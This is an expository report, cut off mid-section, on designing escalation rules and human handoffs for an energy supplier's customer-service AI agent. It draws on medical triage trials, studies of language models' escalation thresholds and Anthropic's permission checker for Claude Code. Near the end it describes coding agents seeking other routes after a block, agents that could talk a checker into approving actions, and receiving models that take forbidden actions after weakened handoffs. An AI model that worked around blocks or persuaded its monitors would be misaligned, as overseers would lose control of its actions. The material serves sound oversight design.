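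The study doesn't show that nurses make dispatch worse, because dispatchers chose which 5% of calls to refer, with no set criteria, and may well have referred the puzzling ones. It also left out calls that ended without an ambulance, where a nurse's advice may have helped most. If each dispatcher had recorded a priority before the nurse joined, the researchers could have seen what the nurse changed. The supplier should log its agent's first decision for the same reason.

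A Dutch study did have both the software's decision and the nurse's for every call. *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* (Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, 2020) covered 1,269 callers with symptoms of a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage that often precedes a stroke). Software proposed an urgency, and the nurse could change it, often after consulting a doctor. Nurses overruled the software in 43% of calls, and two thirds of those changes were upward. Sensitivity for strokes and other life-threatening conditions rose from 72% to 86%, while specificity fell from 48% to 40%. Nurses therefore caught about 97 more patients and raised about 46 more false alarms, a far better ratio than any in Quebec. The high base rate helped, since more than half of these callers were seriously ill. The researchers had to infer the final urgency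 in about a fifth of calls because the nurse had not recorded it.

At NHS 111 in England, clinicians ring back about half of the callers assessed by scripted handlers and triage them again, mostly lowering the urgency. Earlier work by Sexton, Grimley and colleagues found that clinicians lowered it in 74% of these calls and raised it in about 12%. Their 2025 paper, *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, linked 98,946 of the calls to hospital records. The clinicians cut the number of patients judged to need care within two hours from 70,428 to 19,984. Of those who remained, 46% went to an emergency department, compared with 21% of the original group.

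But the clinicians who rang back also downgraded people who were very ill. Emergency departments later rated 3,003 of the patients as needing immediate or very urgent care. The script had assigned 53% of them to care within an hour, but the clinicians assigned only 23%. The odds of giving a low urgency to a patient who was then admitted to hospital also varied about sixteenfold across the middle 95% of clinicians.

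A Danish comparison, *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners*, also found safer triage with software. Nurses using decision software under-triaged 3.7% of calls, compared with 7.3% for family doctors, but the nurses over-triaged more often. The two groups differ in training as well as tools, so the software may not explain the whole difference in safety.

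The Dutch and English results suggest that whether judgement is allowed to raise or lower a case's urgency matters a great deal. The Dutch nurses mostly used their discretion to raise urgency, and they caught more strokes. The English clinicians avoided a lot of unnecessary urgent care by mostly lowering urgency, but they also missed more emergencies.

### Models have thresholds of their own

Triage nurses differ in how much it takes to alarm them. *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds* used an experiment to estimate each nurse's threshold for rating a case at least "yellow" rather than "green", and found that the estimates were closely related to the nurses' real decisions over a year.

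DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose cost-ratio rule set the supplier's threshold, looked for similar thresholds in eight language models. Their test cases came from records of real human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers called a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each model first predicted the human's decision. In a second turn, it received its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

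Most prompts included an accuracy signal, such as a statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied this figure to find the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. A model with a low threshold acts even when it is likely to be wrong.

| Family | Implicit thresholds |
|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B 56%, Qwen3.5-397B 81% |
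| GPT | GPT-5-mini 53%, GPT-5-nano 91% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick 92%, Llama 3.3 70B over 100% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B 85%, Mixtral 8x7B over 100% |

A threshold over 100% comes from extending a fitted line, and means that the model tended to escalate even when the signal indicated that the model was almost certainly right. Neither family nor size predicts the threshold. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini had a far lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano. If the supplier switched between the two GPT models to save money, its handoff rate could change drastically even with the same instructions. Newer models will have different thresholds, so the supplier has to measure the one it uses.

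The models' escalation thresholds also had little to do with their confidence in their own accuracy. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, yet it still escalated most cases. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. On individual sets of cases, the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

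The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They counted how often each model made the better choice by that measure, with and without extended reasoning. For GPT-5-mini, they compared the medium reasoning setting with the minimal one.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
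| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B barely responded to the costs until it could reason about them. Reasoning alone improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, so its decisions were no better overall. GPT-5-mini improved with either change. Even with both, it made the more expensive choice about one time in eight, in a test that told it how accurate it was likely to be. The reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition rather than 250, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

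Fine-tuning (further training on examples) appeared to solve the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model then chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including film choices, which were not in the training examples.

When the researchers removed the signal, the model's score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% overstates the model's ability, because at extreme cost ratios almost any guess leads to the right choice. At a ratio of 4, where the accuracy figure affects the choice more, the score was 48% to 68%. The training had taught the model a calculation that a line of ordinary code could do, but not how to tell when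 it was likely to be wrong. At the supplier's ratio of 100 to 1, an agent that put its accuracy at 80% on every case would hand over all 10,000.

### Deciding partway through a case

An agent can decide whether to escalate throughout a task, rather than only once at the start or end. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats escalation as a stopping problem, in which a small model works through a task step by step and can pass it to a stronger one at any point.

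The small model keeps a running estimate, called the belief, of the probability that its finished answer will be right. Each step produces a signal, such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The model uses the signal's likelihood ratio to update the belief, as a doctor updates an estimate after a red flag. A signal twice as common in failed attempts as in successful ones lowers a belief of 60% to 43%. The likelihood ratios come from past attempts that somebody has marked as right or wrong, because a confident-sounding answer may still be wrong.

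The simplest version of the rule compares handing over now with finishing the task alone. The model should hand over when

belief < *q* − *g*/*L* + *r*/*L*,

where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right, *g* the cost of handing over, *L* the cost of a wrong answer and *r* the cost of the remaining steps. In Shaikh's simulation, *q* is 0.90, *g* is 0.15 and *L* is 1, so at the last step, with nothing left to pay for, the threshold is 75%.

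This rule leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence. In the simulation, the belief starts at 60% and the first threshold is 83%, so the small model handed over 62% of tasks after a single step. The best policy also takes into account what the next signal might show. Its threshold stayed at 8% or lower until the final step. This cut the share of tasks handed over from 68% to 40% and raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0%. Shaikh proves that the best policy is always a threshold on the belief, though the threshold may differ from step to step. The proof assumes that the signals are independent of one another given whether the answer will be right, which is not true of real text.

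Shaikh's main conclusion is that accurate beliefs matter more than a clever rule. At the threshold where handing over and continuing lead to the same loss, using estimated beliefs increases the loss by at most *L* times the average gap between the estimated and true beliefs. In the simulation, when 30% of the failing tasks produced the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%, just when more handovers were needed. No threshold can fix this, since those failing tasks look like successful ones. The psychiatric chatbots described earlier had the same problem, reporting high confidence on every emergency they missed.

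The rule still matters somewhat, as the hasty version shows. But a single fixed threshold, tuned on the simulation, got 95.8% of tasks right at the same cost as the best policy, so refining the rule further could add little.

The test on real models was small, with one pair of coding models and 257 short programming tasks. It used a constant threshold, so it did not test the step-by-step policy. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks. With a threshold of 50%, it handed 37% of them to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7% while generating slightly fewer words than the small model would have alone. However, early beliefs were barely better than chance at separating successes from failures. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.51 near the start, rising to 0.76 at the end.

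More importantly for the supplier, the task goes to a stronger model, not to a person. A stronger model is available immediately and charges by the word, while an adviser may have a queue. The larger of the two coding models also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one got wrong. Programming tasks come with tests that show at once whether the answer works, whereas the supplier may not learn for weeks that its agent misread a message about a ventilator. It would therefore struggle to collect the marked examples that the method needs.

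### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data from everyday use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This is partly because Anthropic trains the model in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming.

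Most of these stops have little to do with danger. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). It stopped to ask for approval before an action in 11% of cases. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The data leave out the times Claude should have stopped but didn't, so they can't be used to calculate sensitivity, the share of necessary stops it made. An agent that asks more often on harder tasks has some useful sense of difficulty, but it could still fail to stop on a short, easy-looking task that deletes a database.

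### A language model against a rule-structured tool

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two triage tools for patients. In one, GPT-5.2 followed a set of prompts and judged the urgency itself. In the other, a statistical model and a decision tree set the urgency and determined most of the yes-or-no questions, while a language model handled the wording. The researchers ran both on 10,030 emergency-department records and compared the results with the triage nurse's rating on a five-level scale.

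| | Language model judges | Rule-structured tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct urgency | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Urgency too low | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Urgency too high | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Most urgent patients rated too low | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Most urgent patients rated at least two levels too low | 1.9% | 45.1% |

The rule-structured tool did worse than the other tool even though the researchers tested it on the records they had used to build it, which should have helped it. One likely reason is that it treated symptoms missing from the record as absent, the mistake that the supplier's "unresolved" category is meant to prevent. The tools also used different language models for some steps, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. Both tools did badly with the most urgent patients, partly because the nurses, unlike the tools, had seen the patients and taken vital signs.

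The rule-structured tool was more consistent. When the researchers ran 40 cases 20 times each, it gave each case the same urgency rating every time, while the language model gave its most common answer in 85% of runs on average. The rule-structured tool also did slightly better on 12 simulated strokes, heart attacks and blood clots in the lung. It rated eight correctly and one too low, while the language model rated six correctly and three too low. Twelve cases are too few to be conclusive, but the argument for a fixed rule is strongest for these conditions.

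The large comparison does not show that a supplier's gas rule is a bad idea. The tool that performed worse had to place every patient on a scale using a short list of yes-or-no answers, whereas the gas rule applies only when one cue is present and otherwise leaves the decision to the agent.

### Judgement that can add handoffs but not cancel them

The evidence favours fixed rules for a few catastrophic cues, with the agent free to hand over other cases as well but never to cancel a handoff that a rule has triggered. For the supplier, the division might look like this:

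| Situation | What decides | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is about to cut off a supply | Software blocks the action until a person approves it | Explain why it proposed the action |
| Smell of gas, threat to medical equipment, talk of suicide | A fixed rule fires when the cue appears | Add context to the handoff |
| Worrying facts that match no rule | The agent's judgement | Hand over, giving a reason |
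| Low confidence and nothing else | The agent's judgement | Ask the customer a question first |

The block on disconnections is the most dependable of these, because software can detect the command regardless of how the agent judges the case. The gas rule still relies on a model to spot the cue, so it can fail if the model misreads the message. The separate cue-listing step described earlier at least prevents the agent from explaining the cue away.

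Letting the agent cancel gas alarms would save very little. The rule produces 20 false alarms a week at £5 each, so cancelling them all would save £100 a week. The agent would also see 18 real cases a week, and if it wrongly cancelled one in 90 of them, at £500 per miss, the losses would equal the saving. A missed gas leak surely costs more than the average miss. The customer whose leak an engineer fixed last week will have to spend a minute with an adviser, who can cancel the alarm after reading the case.

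Fixed rules only work if they are narrow. NHS 111 shows why a service might want somebody to cancel alarms, since its script marked 70,428 of 98,946 callers as needing care within two hours. If one of the supplier's rules raised alarms that often, staff should review the cases it flagged and change it, as the canton of Vaud did when it dropped its rule about police calls. Staff would be using evidence to change the rule for everyone, whereas an agent that cancels alarms makes an exception each time it finds a customer's explanation convincing.

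The supplier should record whether a rule or the agent's judgement caused each handoff, so that it can check the ones the agent adds. At the supplier's prices, these pay for themselves if at least one in 100 turns out to be an emergency that the rules missed. If the rate is lower, staff can change the agent's instructions, but they should not simply cap the number of handoffs, because a cap would cancel whichever came last in the week. A fixed gate like the one in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* suits requests where nothing dangerous is at stake, such as a customer's request to discuss tariffs with a person.

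Some coding agents already combine fixed rules with judgement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which permission rules apply before a classifier judges each action. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

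## What happens after the handoff

A tripwire can stop the agent and send the case to an adviser, but the customer is no safer until the adviser acts. If the supplier's tripwire catches 90% of its 50 weekly emergencies and advisers deal properly with 60% of those, 27 customers get the help they need. A stricter tripwire that caught 96% would raise that to about 29. If advisers instead dealt properly with 80%, it would rise to 36, with no extra false alarms.

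Two randomised trials in medicine found no clear benefit from new ways of raising the alarm. In both, staff often failed to act on the warning.

### Emergency teams that staff often did not call

A medical emergency team is a group of doctors and nurses, usually from intensive care, who come to an ordinary ward when a patient starts to deteriorate. Ward staff call the team when a patient meets a fixed criterion, such as a pulse above 140 or a systolic blood pressure below 90, or when they are seriously worried for any other reason.

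The MERIT trial tested these teams in 23 Australian hospitals that did not yet have one, randomly assigning 12 to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. The 12 hospitals spent four months teaching staff when to call, with lectures, videotapes, posters and a list of the criteria on every identity badge. The trial's researchers then counted events for six months. The trial failed to show a benefit, and *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) summarises it and discusses why.

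| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without a team | Hospitals with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned admissions to intensive care | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| All three outcomes combined | 5.86 | 5.31 |

Calls nearly tripled, but chance could easily explain the differences in outcome. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. That figure leaves out any patients whom an early call kept out of intensive care, so the share among all patients who met the criteria may be higher.

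Chrysochoou and Gunn think the most likely explanation for the result is that the trial was too small. Its planners expected 18 hospitals to be enough to detect a 30% reduction, but it would have taken more than 100, because serious events were rarer than expected and hospitals differed more from one another. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell in both groups during the trial, perhaps because the hospitals without a team had heard about the idea. MERIT therefore shows only that putting the criteria on every badge did not get staff to call reliably, not that emergency teams are useless.

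*The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (Chen, Bellomo and colleagues, 2009), a later analysis of the same data, looks more encouraging. It examined the share of emergency calls that staff made early, before a cardiac arrest or death. For every ten-percentage-point rise in that share, hospitals had 2.0 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests and 0.94 fewer unexpected deaths per 10,000 admissions, though admissions to intensive care did not fall. But part of this relationship follows from the definition of an early call. A hospital with few cardiac arrests makes few calls for them, so a larger share of its calls will count as early even if the early calls achieve nothing. And whatever early calls achieve, staff did not call the team for most of the patients who went on to have a cardiac arrest, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet (2010), a US government site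 on patient safety.

The supplier avoids this first kind of failure because its software applies the rules without a person's reluctance to bother a senior colleague. Its risk comes after the handoff, when an adviser may have the case on screen and do nothing with it.

### Alerts that did not change what dispatchers did

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested what happens after the handoff with emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen. A machine-learning model analyzed emergency calls and calculated, second by second, the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but those who accepted it had instructions to send an ambulance and a doctor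 at once.

Across all the calls it processed, the model recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. Yet among the 654 confirmed arrests in the trial, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. In 22 calls, the dispatcher never recognised the arrest even though the alert was on the screen.

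False alarms are an obvious possible explanation, since about 82% of the alerts were wrong. The supplier's advisers would face a worse ratio, with 92% of handoffs unnecessary. But in nearly two thirds of the false alerts in Copenhagen, the patient got the full cardiac-arrest response anyway, so most of those alerts were not absurd. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, including the suppressed ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest.

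Blomberg and colleagues conclude that they should have given the dispatchers more training in using the alerts. The dispatchers also had little room to improve. The trial included only calls in which the model had raised an alert, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests in those calls unaided. Acting on every alert could therefore have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the researchers had sized the trial to detect.

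An alert of this kind changes nothing if the recipient ignores it. A tripwire on disconnections stops the agent, so the customer's supply stays on even if the adviser does nothing. But stopping the agent does not stop a gas leak, so when a customer reports a smell of gas, the handoff depends on the adviser as much as the Copenhagen alerts depended on the dispatcher.

### What Kaiser Permanente did differently

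Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, assigned specific people to respond to alerts. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes its programme at 19 hospitals in northern California. Every hour, software estimated each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. It raised an alert when the risk reached 8%, which produced about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

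The alerts went to specially trained remote nurses and were never shown to ward staff. The remote nurses read the patient's record and then contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, a role that was staffed around the clock and had no regular patients. The rapid-response nurse did a standard assessment and contacted the patient's doctor, who could start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange palliative care. The remote nurses then checked that the hospital had followed the procedure.

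| | MERIT | Copenhagen | Kaiser Permanente |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who spots the warning signs | Ward staff, using printed criteria | Software | Software |
| Who hears first | The emergency team, if staff call it | The dispatcher handling the call | A remote nurse who screens alerts |
| What happens next | The team goes to the patient | The dispatcher may ignore the alert | A nurse with no other patients makes a set assessment |
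| Who checks that it happened | Left to each hospital | Nobody during the call | The remote nurse |
| Result | No clear benefit | No clear benefit | Fewer deaths, in a non-randomised comparison |

The comparison covers 43,949 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold. Where the programme was running, 15.8% of these patients died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% where it was not. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower (confidence interval 10% to 22%). Escobar and colleagues estimate that this amounts to about 520 fewer deaths a year. Patients who never triggered an alert did no worse, so there was no sign the programme drew care away from them.

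This is impressive for a tripwire with a sensitivity of only 49%. The supplier's tripwire catches nearly twice as large a share of its emergencies, but nobody knows how often the advisers act on the ones it catches.

However, Kaiser introduced the programme hospital by hospital rather than assigning patients to it at random. The order mostly suited the installation teams, and many of the comparison patients came from earlier years. Escobar and colleagues adjusted for the general trend over time. They could not find consistent changes in what clinicians did for patients after an alert, though some change should have been visible if the alerts saved lives. They accept that a broader change in the hospitals' culture might explain the lower death rate.

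The study also cannot separate the effects of the programme's parts, because hiding the alerts, screening them, freeing a nurse from other duties and offering palliative care were all introduced together. Two studies that Escobar and colleagues discuss suggest that the software alone would not have been enough. In a randomised trial, alerts shown to clinicians shortened hospital stays but reduced neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care. In another hospital system, ward nurses largely ignored an automated warning score that produced too many alerts, and outcomes did not change.

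Alerts can also get a response without screening. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes a system at Stanford Hospital that alerts the patient's nurse and doctor together and prompts them to meet and work through a checklist. Like Kaiser's system, Stanford's specifies the next action, so the recipients don't have to work out what to do.

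### How carefully people check an agent's requests

Alarm fatigue is the drop in attention that happens when most alerts turn out to be false. Much of the evidence for it in AI oversight comes from coding agents, because many of them ask the user's permission before running a command, sometimes hundreds of times in a session.

In the August 2026 post about its coding agent, Anthropic reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that the check had let through.

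Testers who encountered the dangerous command early in the session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic sells the coding agent and published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which makes them easier for an automated check to catch than a real mistake would be. The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a developer would protect a live database, but it is still very low for commands that anyone reading the prompt should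 have refused.

People did much better in an independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided whether to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

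Several differences probably account for the gap. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions such as "read recent bank transactions" instead of commands, they answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them deserved a refusal. Yan's study also counted milder actions as mistakes. Only 4 of the 34 participants stopped the agent from phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, whereas 27 stopped it from announcing the user's trip publicly.

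For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so sparing people routine prompts brought no improvement. The session lasted about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to build up. Participants also rated their control as high in every version of the study, so the supplier can't rely on its advisers' own accounts of how carefully they read handoffs.

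How well users can review an agent's actions also depends on what the prompt shows. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because a plan gives the user more to disagree with, and most single actions are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But a plan states what the agent is trying to do, which is often unclear from a single command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will delete.

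Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. An adviser who sees "Approve disconnection?" 40 times a week will probably do the same. The adviser would have more reason to stop and read if the request showed who lives at the address, what they last wrote and how long the house would be without power.

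### A second look before the human

One way to reduce false alarms is to check each alarm again before it reaches a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes an automated version. A fast first stage gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether an action looks dangerous, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, a slower second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

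Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the checker to make a bad decision. It also found that including the agent's messages and action results made the checker less accurate.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
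| Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The fall in false alarms is well established, at least for work by Anthropic's own staff. The estimated rise in misses is much less precise because it reflects only about five of the 52 dangerous actions, but misses also rose on the artificial data leaks.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but accepted a weak sign that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up some proposed code has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A second reviewer of the supplier's cases could make the same kind of mistake by recognising a possible gas leak but accepting the customer's remark that an engineer came last week.

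Suppose the supplier used a tripwire with these error rates. It would then have the following week:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 846 | 40 |
| Emergencies caught | 47 | 41 or 42 |
| Emergencies missed | 3 | 8 or 9 |
| False alarms per real case | 18 | 1 |

The second look removes about 806 false alarms but misses about five more emergencies. If each handoff costs £5 and each missed emergency costs £500, the second look saves money overall. It would lose money if each missed emergency cost more than about £780.

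That calculation assumes that advisers treat each handoff equally well in both weeks. The second look would do better on emergencies too if the shorter list led advisers to deal properly with about an eighth more of the emergencies they receive, say 90% instead of 80%. Nobody has measured whether advisers improve by that much when false alarms become rare, and Yan's second group is a reason for caution. The supplier could test this by giving half of its handoffs a second look.

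A second look should not override the supplier's fixed rules on gas, medical equipment, suicide and disconnections, for the same reason that the agent should not. It is suited to handoffs the agent adds on its own judgement. For cases under the fixed rules, it could still be used to set the order in which advisers open them. Kaiser's remote nurses also provide a second look, but a human one.

NHS 111 provides another human example, with much more data. As described earlier, Sexton and colleagues found that clinicians who rang callers back removed most of the unnecessary urgency but also downgraded many patients who turned out to be very ill. Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025) give a more favourable account in *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*. They studied 972,221 calls about children in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2014 and 2017. A clinician took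 part in about a quarter of them, usually after a handler had gone through the script.

| Advice to the caller | Handler alone | With a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Look after the child at home | 0.9% | 31% |
| See a family doctor or similar service | 73% | 45% |
| Go to an emergency department | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Ambulance | 5.3% | 2.4% |

Clinicians advised a far larger share of the children to stay at home, yet those children were less likely to enter hospital within the next week by a route other than the emergency department (odds ratio 0.7). Children who went to the emergency department on a clinician's advice were somewhat more likely to need admission. Parents were also more likely to follow a clinician's advice to stay at home. The clinicians did not receive a random selection of calls, and the researchers could adjust only for factors such as age, deprivation and the broad type of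 complaint.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Lewis and colleagues mainly show that children whom clinicians kept at home rarely turned out to need hospital care, a finding that resembles the supplier's negative predictive value. Sexton and colleagues' figures for very ill patients measure under-triage, which is the measure the supplier should use to judge its second look.

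### What the handoff should contain

A correct warning can fail to stop the next agent if the handoff weakens it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,296 runs in which one AI model had correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval. A model then wrote a handoff, and a separate call to a model acted on it without seeing the full record. The receiving model never took the forbidden action when the handoff passed on the reason to stop unchanged. It took that action in 31.9% of runs when the handoff had been through several rounds of summary, and in 60.8% when the handoff left the problem for someone else to own.

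The summaries often still mentioned the problem. One described a missing approval as a formality that should not hold up a deadline. The next model noted that approval was missing and tried to send the document anyway.

Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged handoffs by adding four facts: that work must stop, which condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what is safe to do meanwhile. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Leaving out the instruction to stop raised the rate to 7.0%, while leaving out any one of the other three facts did not change the action.

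The receivers in this study were models instructed to trust the handoff and to proceed if it contained only caveats, so the instructions caused some of the effect. A human adviser might phone to ask, but one with six minutes per case also relies on the summary, where "customer mentions oxygen, may wish to check" is easy to skim past.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds several items to these four, including the original request word for word, what the agent has already tried, why it stopped, and suggested next steps that it clearly labels as suggestions. For the customer who mentions an oxygen machine during a billing dispute, the supplier's handoff might read:

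| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Status | Stopped. Do not disconnect. |
| Condition still open | Nobody has established whether the customer depends on the machine. |
| Who can clear it | An adviser trained in medical-equipment cases |
| Safe in the meantime | Keep the supply on and send no payment demands. |
| What triggered the handoff | Sixth message: "I can't have my oxygen going off" |
| What the customer asked for | Two more weeks to pay |
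| What the agent has done | Offered a payment plan and received no answer |
| Suggestion only | Ring the customer and ask about a backup supply. |

The customer's own words let the adviser catch anything the agent misread. The full conversation should be attached below the summary for the same reason.

Commercial products already transfer this kind of material. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. None of the three examples includes a check that the recipient has understood the case. The supplier could add a simple one by preventing the adviser from closing the case before recording an answer to the open condition.

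### Who answers, and what happens until they do

If a case goes to "the team", everyone may assume that a colleague is handling it. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared by people and agents, routes each escalation to an appropriate person or group. When a worker hands over tasks at the end of a shift, the system reassigns them only after the recipient accepts. The supplier could apply the same rule to its handoffs, counting a case as received only when an adviser accepts it and keeping the clock running until then.

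While it waits, the agent should not look for another way to do what the tripwire stopped. Coding agents often try a different route after a refusal. Anthropic instructs Claude to look for a safer path without working around the block, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user. Letting the agent try another route saves many interruptions, but *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that a new route feels like overreach when the user objected to the aim, not just the method. If the supplier's tripwire stops a disconnection, the agent should not move the customer to a prepayment meter that will cut off the supply when the credit runs out. It can still record a meter reading, and it should keep reading new messages in case the danger grows.

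The supplier also has to decide what happens when nobody replies. Under CHAP, an agent can ask a person a question with a default answer that takes effect after a set time. That is reasonable for an easily reversed choice, such as which of two addresses to put on a letter, but a missing reply should never count as approval for a disconnection. When Claude Code runs with no user to ask, it ends the session after too many blocked actions. Ending the session is safe when the agent's own actions are the danger, but it would be dangerous when a customer reports a smell of gas in the kitchen.

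The supplier's rules might look like this, with time limits that are invented for the example:

| Case | Who must accept it | Time limit | What the agent does meanwhile | If nobody accepts in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell of gas | Emergency desk, day and night | 2 minutes | Gives the gas emergency number at once | Rings the duty manager and repeats the number |
| Talk of suicide | Adviser trained for these calls | 2 minutes | Gives a crisis line's number, keeps the conversation open and stops all debt messages | Rings the duty manager |
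| Threat to medical equipment | Adviser trained in these cases | 15 minutes | Blocks any disconnection and gives the power-cut number if the supply is off | Tries a second adviser, then the duty manager |
| Proposed disconnection | Named adviser in collections | 2 working days | Deals with the rest of the account | The proposal lapses and the supply stays on |
| Worrying facts that match no rule | General adviser | 4 hours | Holds anything it could not reverse | Moves the case to the front of the queue |

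In the first two rows, the customer gets a number to ring before an adviser has seen the case. This protects the customer if the queue is long or the adviser misjudges the message, and it does no harm if the alarm is false.

Someone also has to record what happens after each handoff. *How do I evaluate sessions with human handoffs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends following each case until it is resolved and logging why the agent handed it over, what information the agent passed on, how long the customer waited, what the human did and whether the human had enough information to act. Without the last three, a gas leak report that reached the right desk in two minutes but sat unread until morning would count among the supplier's 45 weekly catches.

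## When people or agents learn what sets off the tripwire

A customer who has waited three days for a reply about her bill may discover that saying "smell of gas" gets her an adviser within two minutes. Gaming means changing a statement or a record to set off a trigger or avoid one. Customers can do it, as can staff who are judged by a target, and an agent can learn to do it in training. A cue that worked well on last year's cases becomes less reliable once somebody has a reason to produce it or hide it.

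### Customers who use the trigger words, and customers who avoid them

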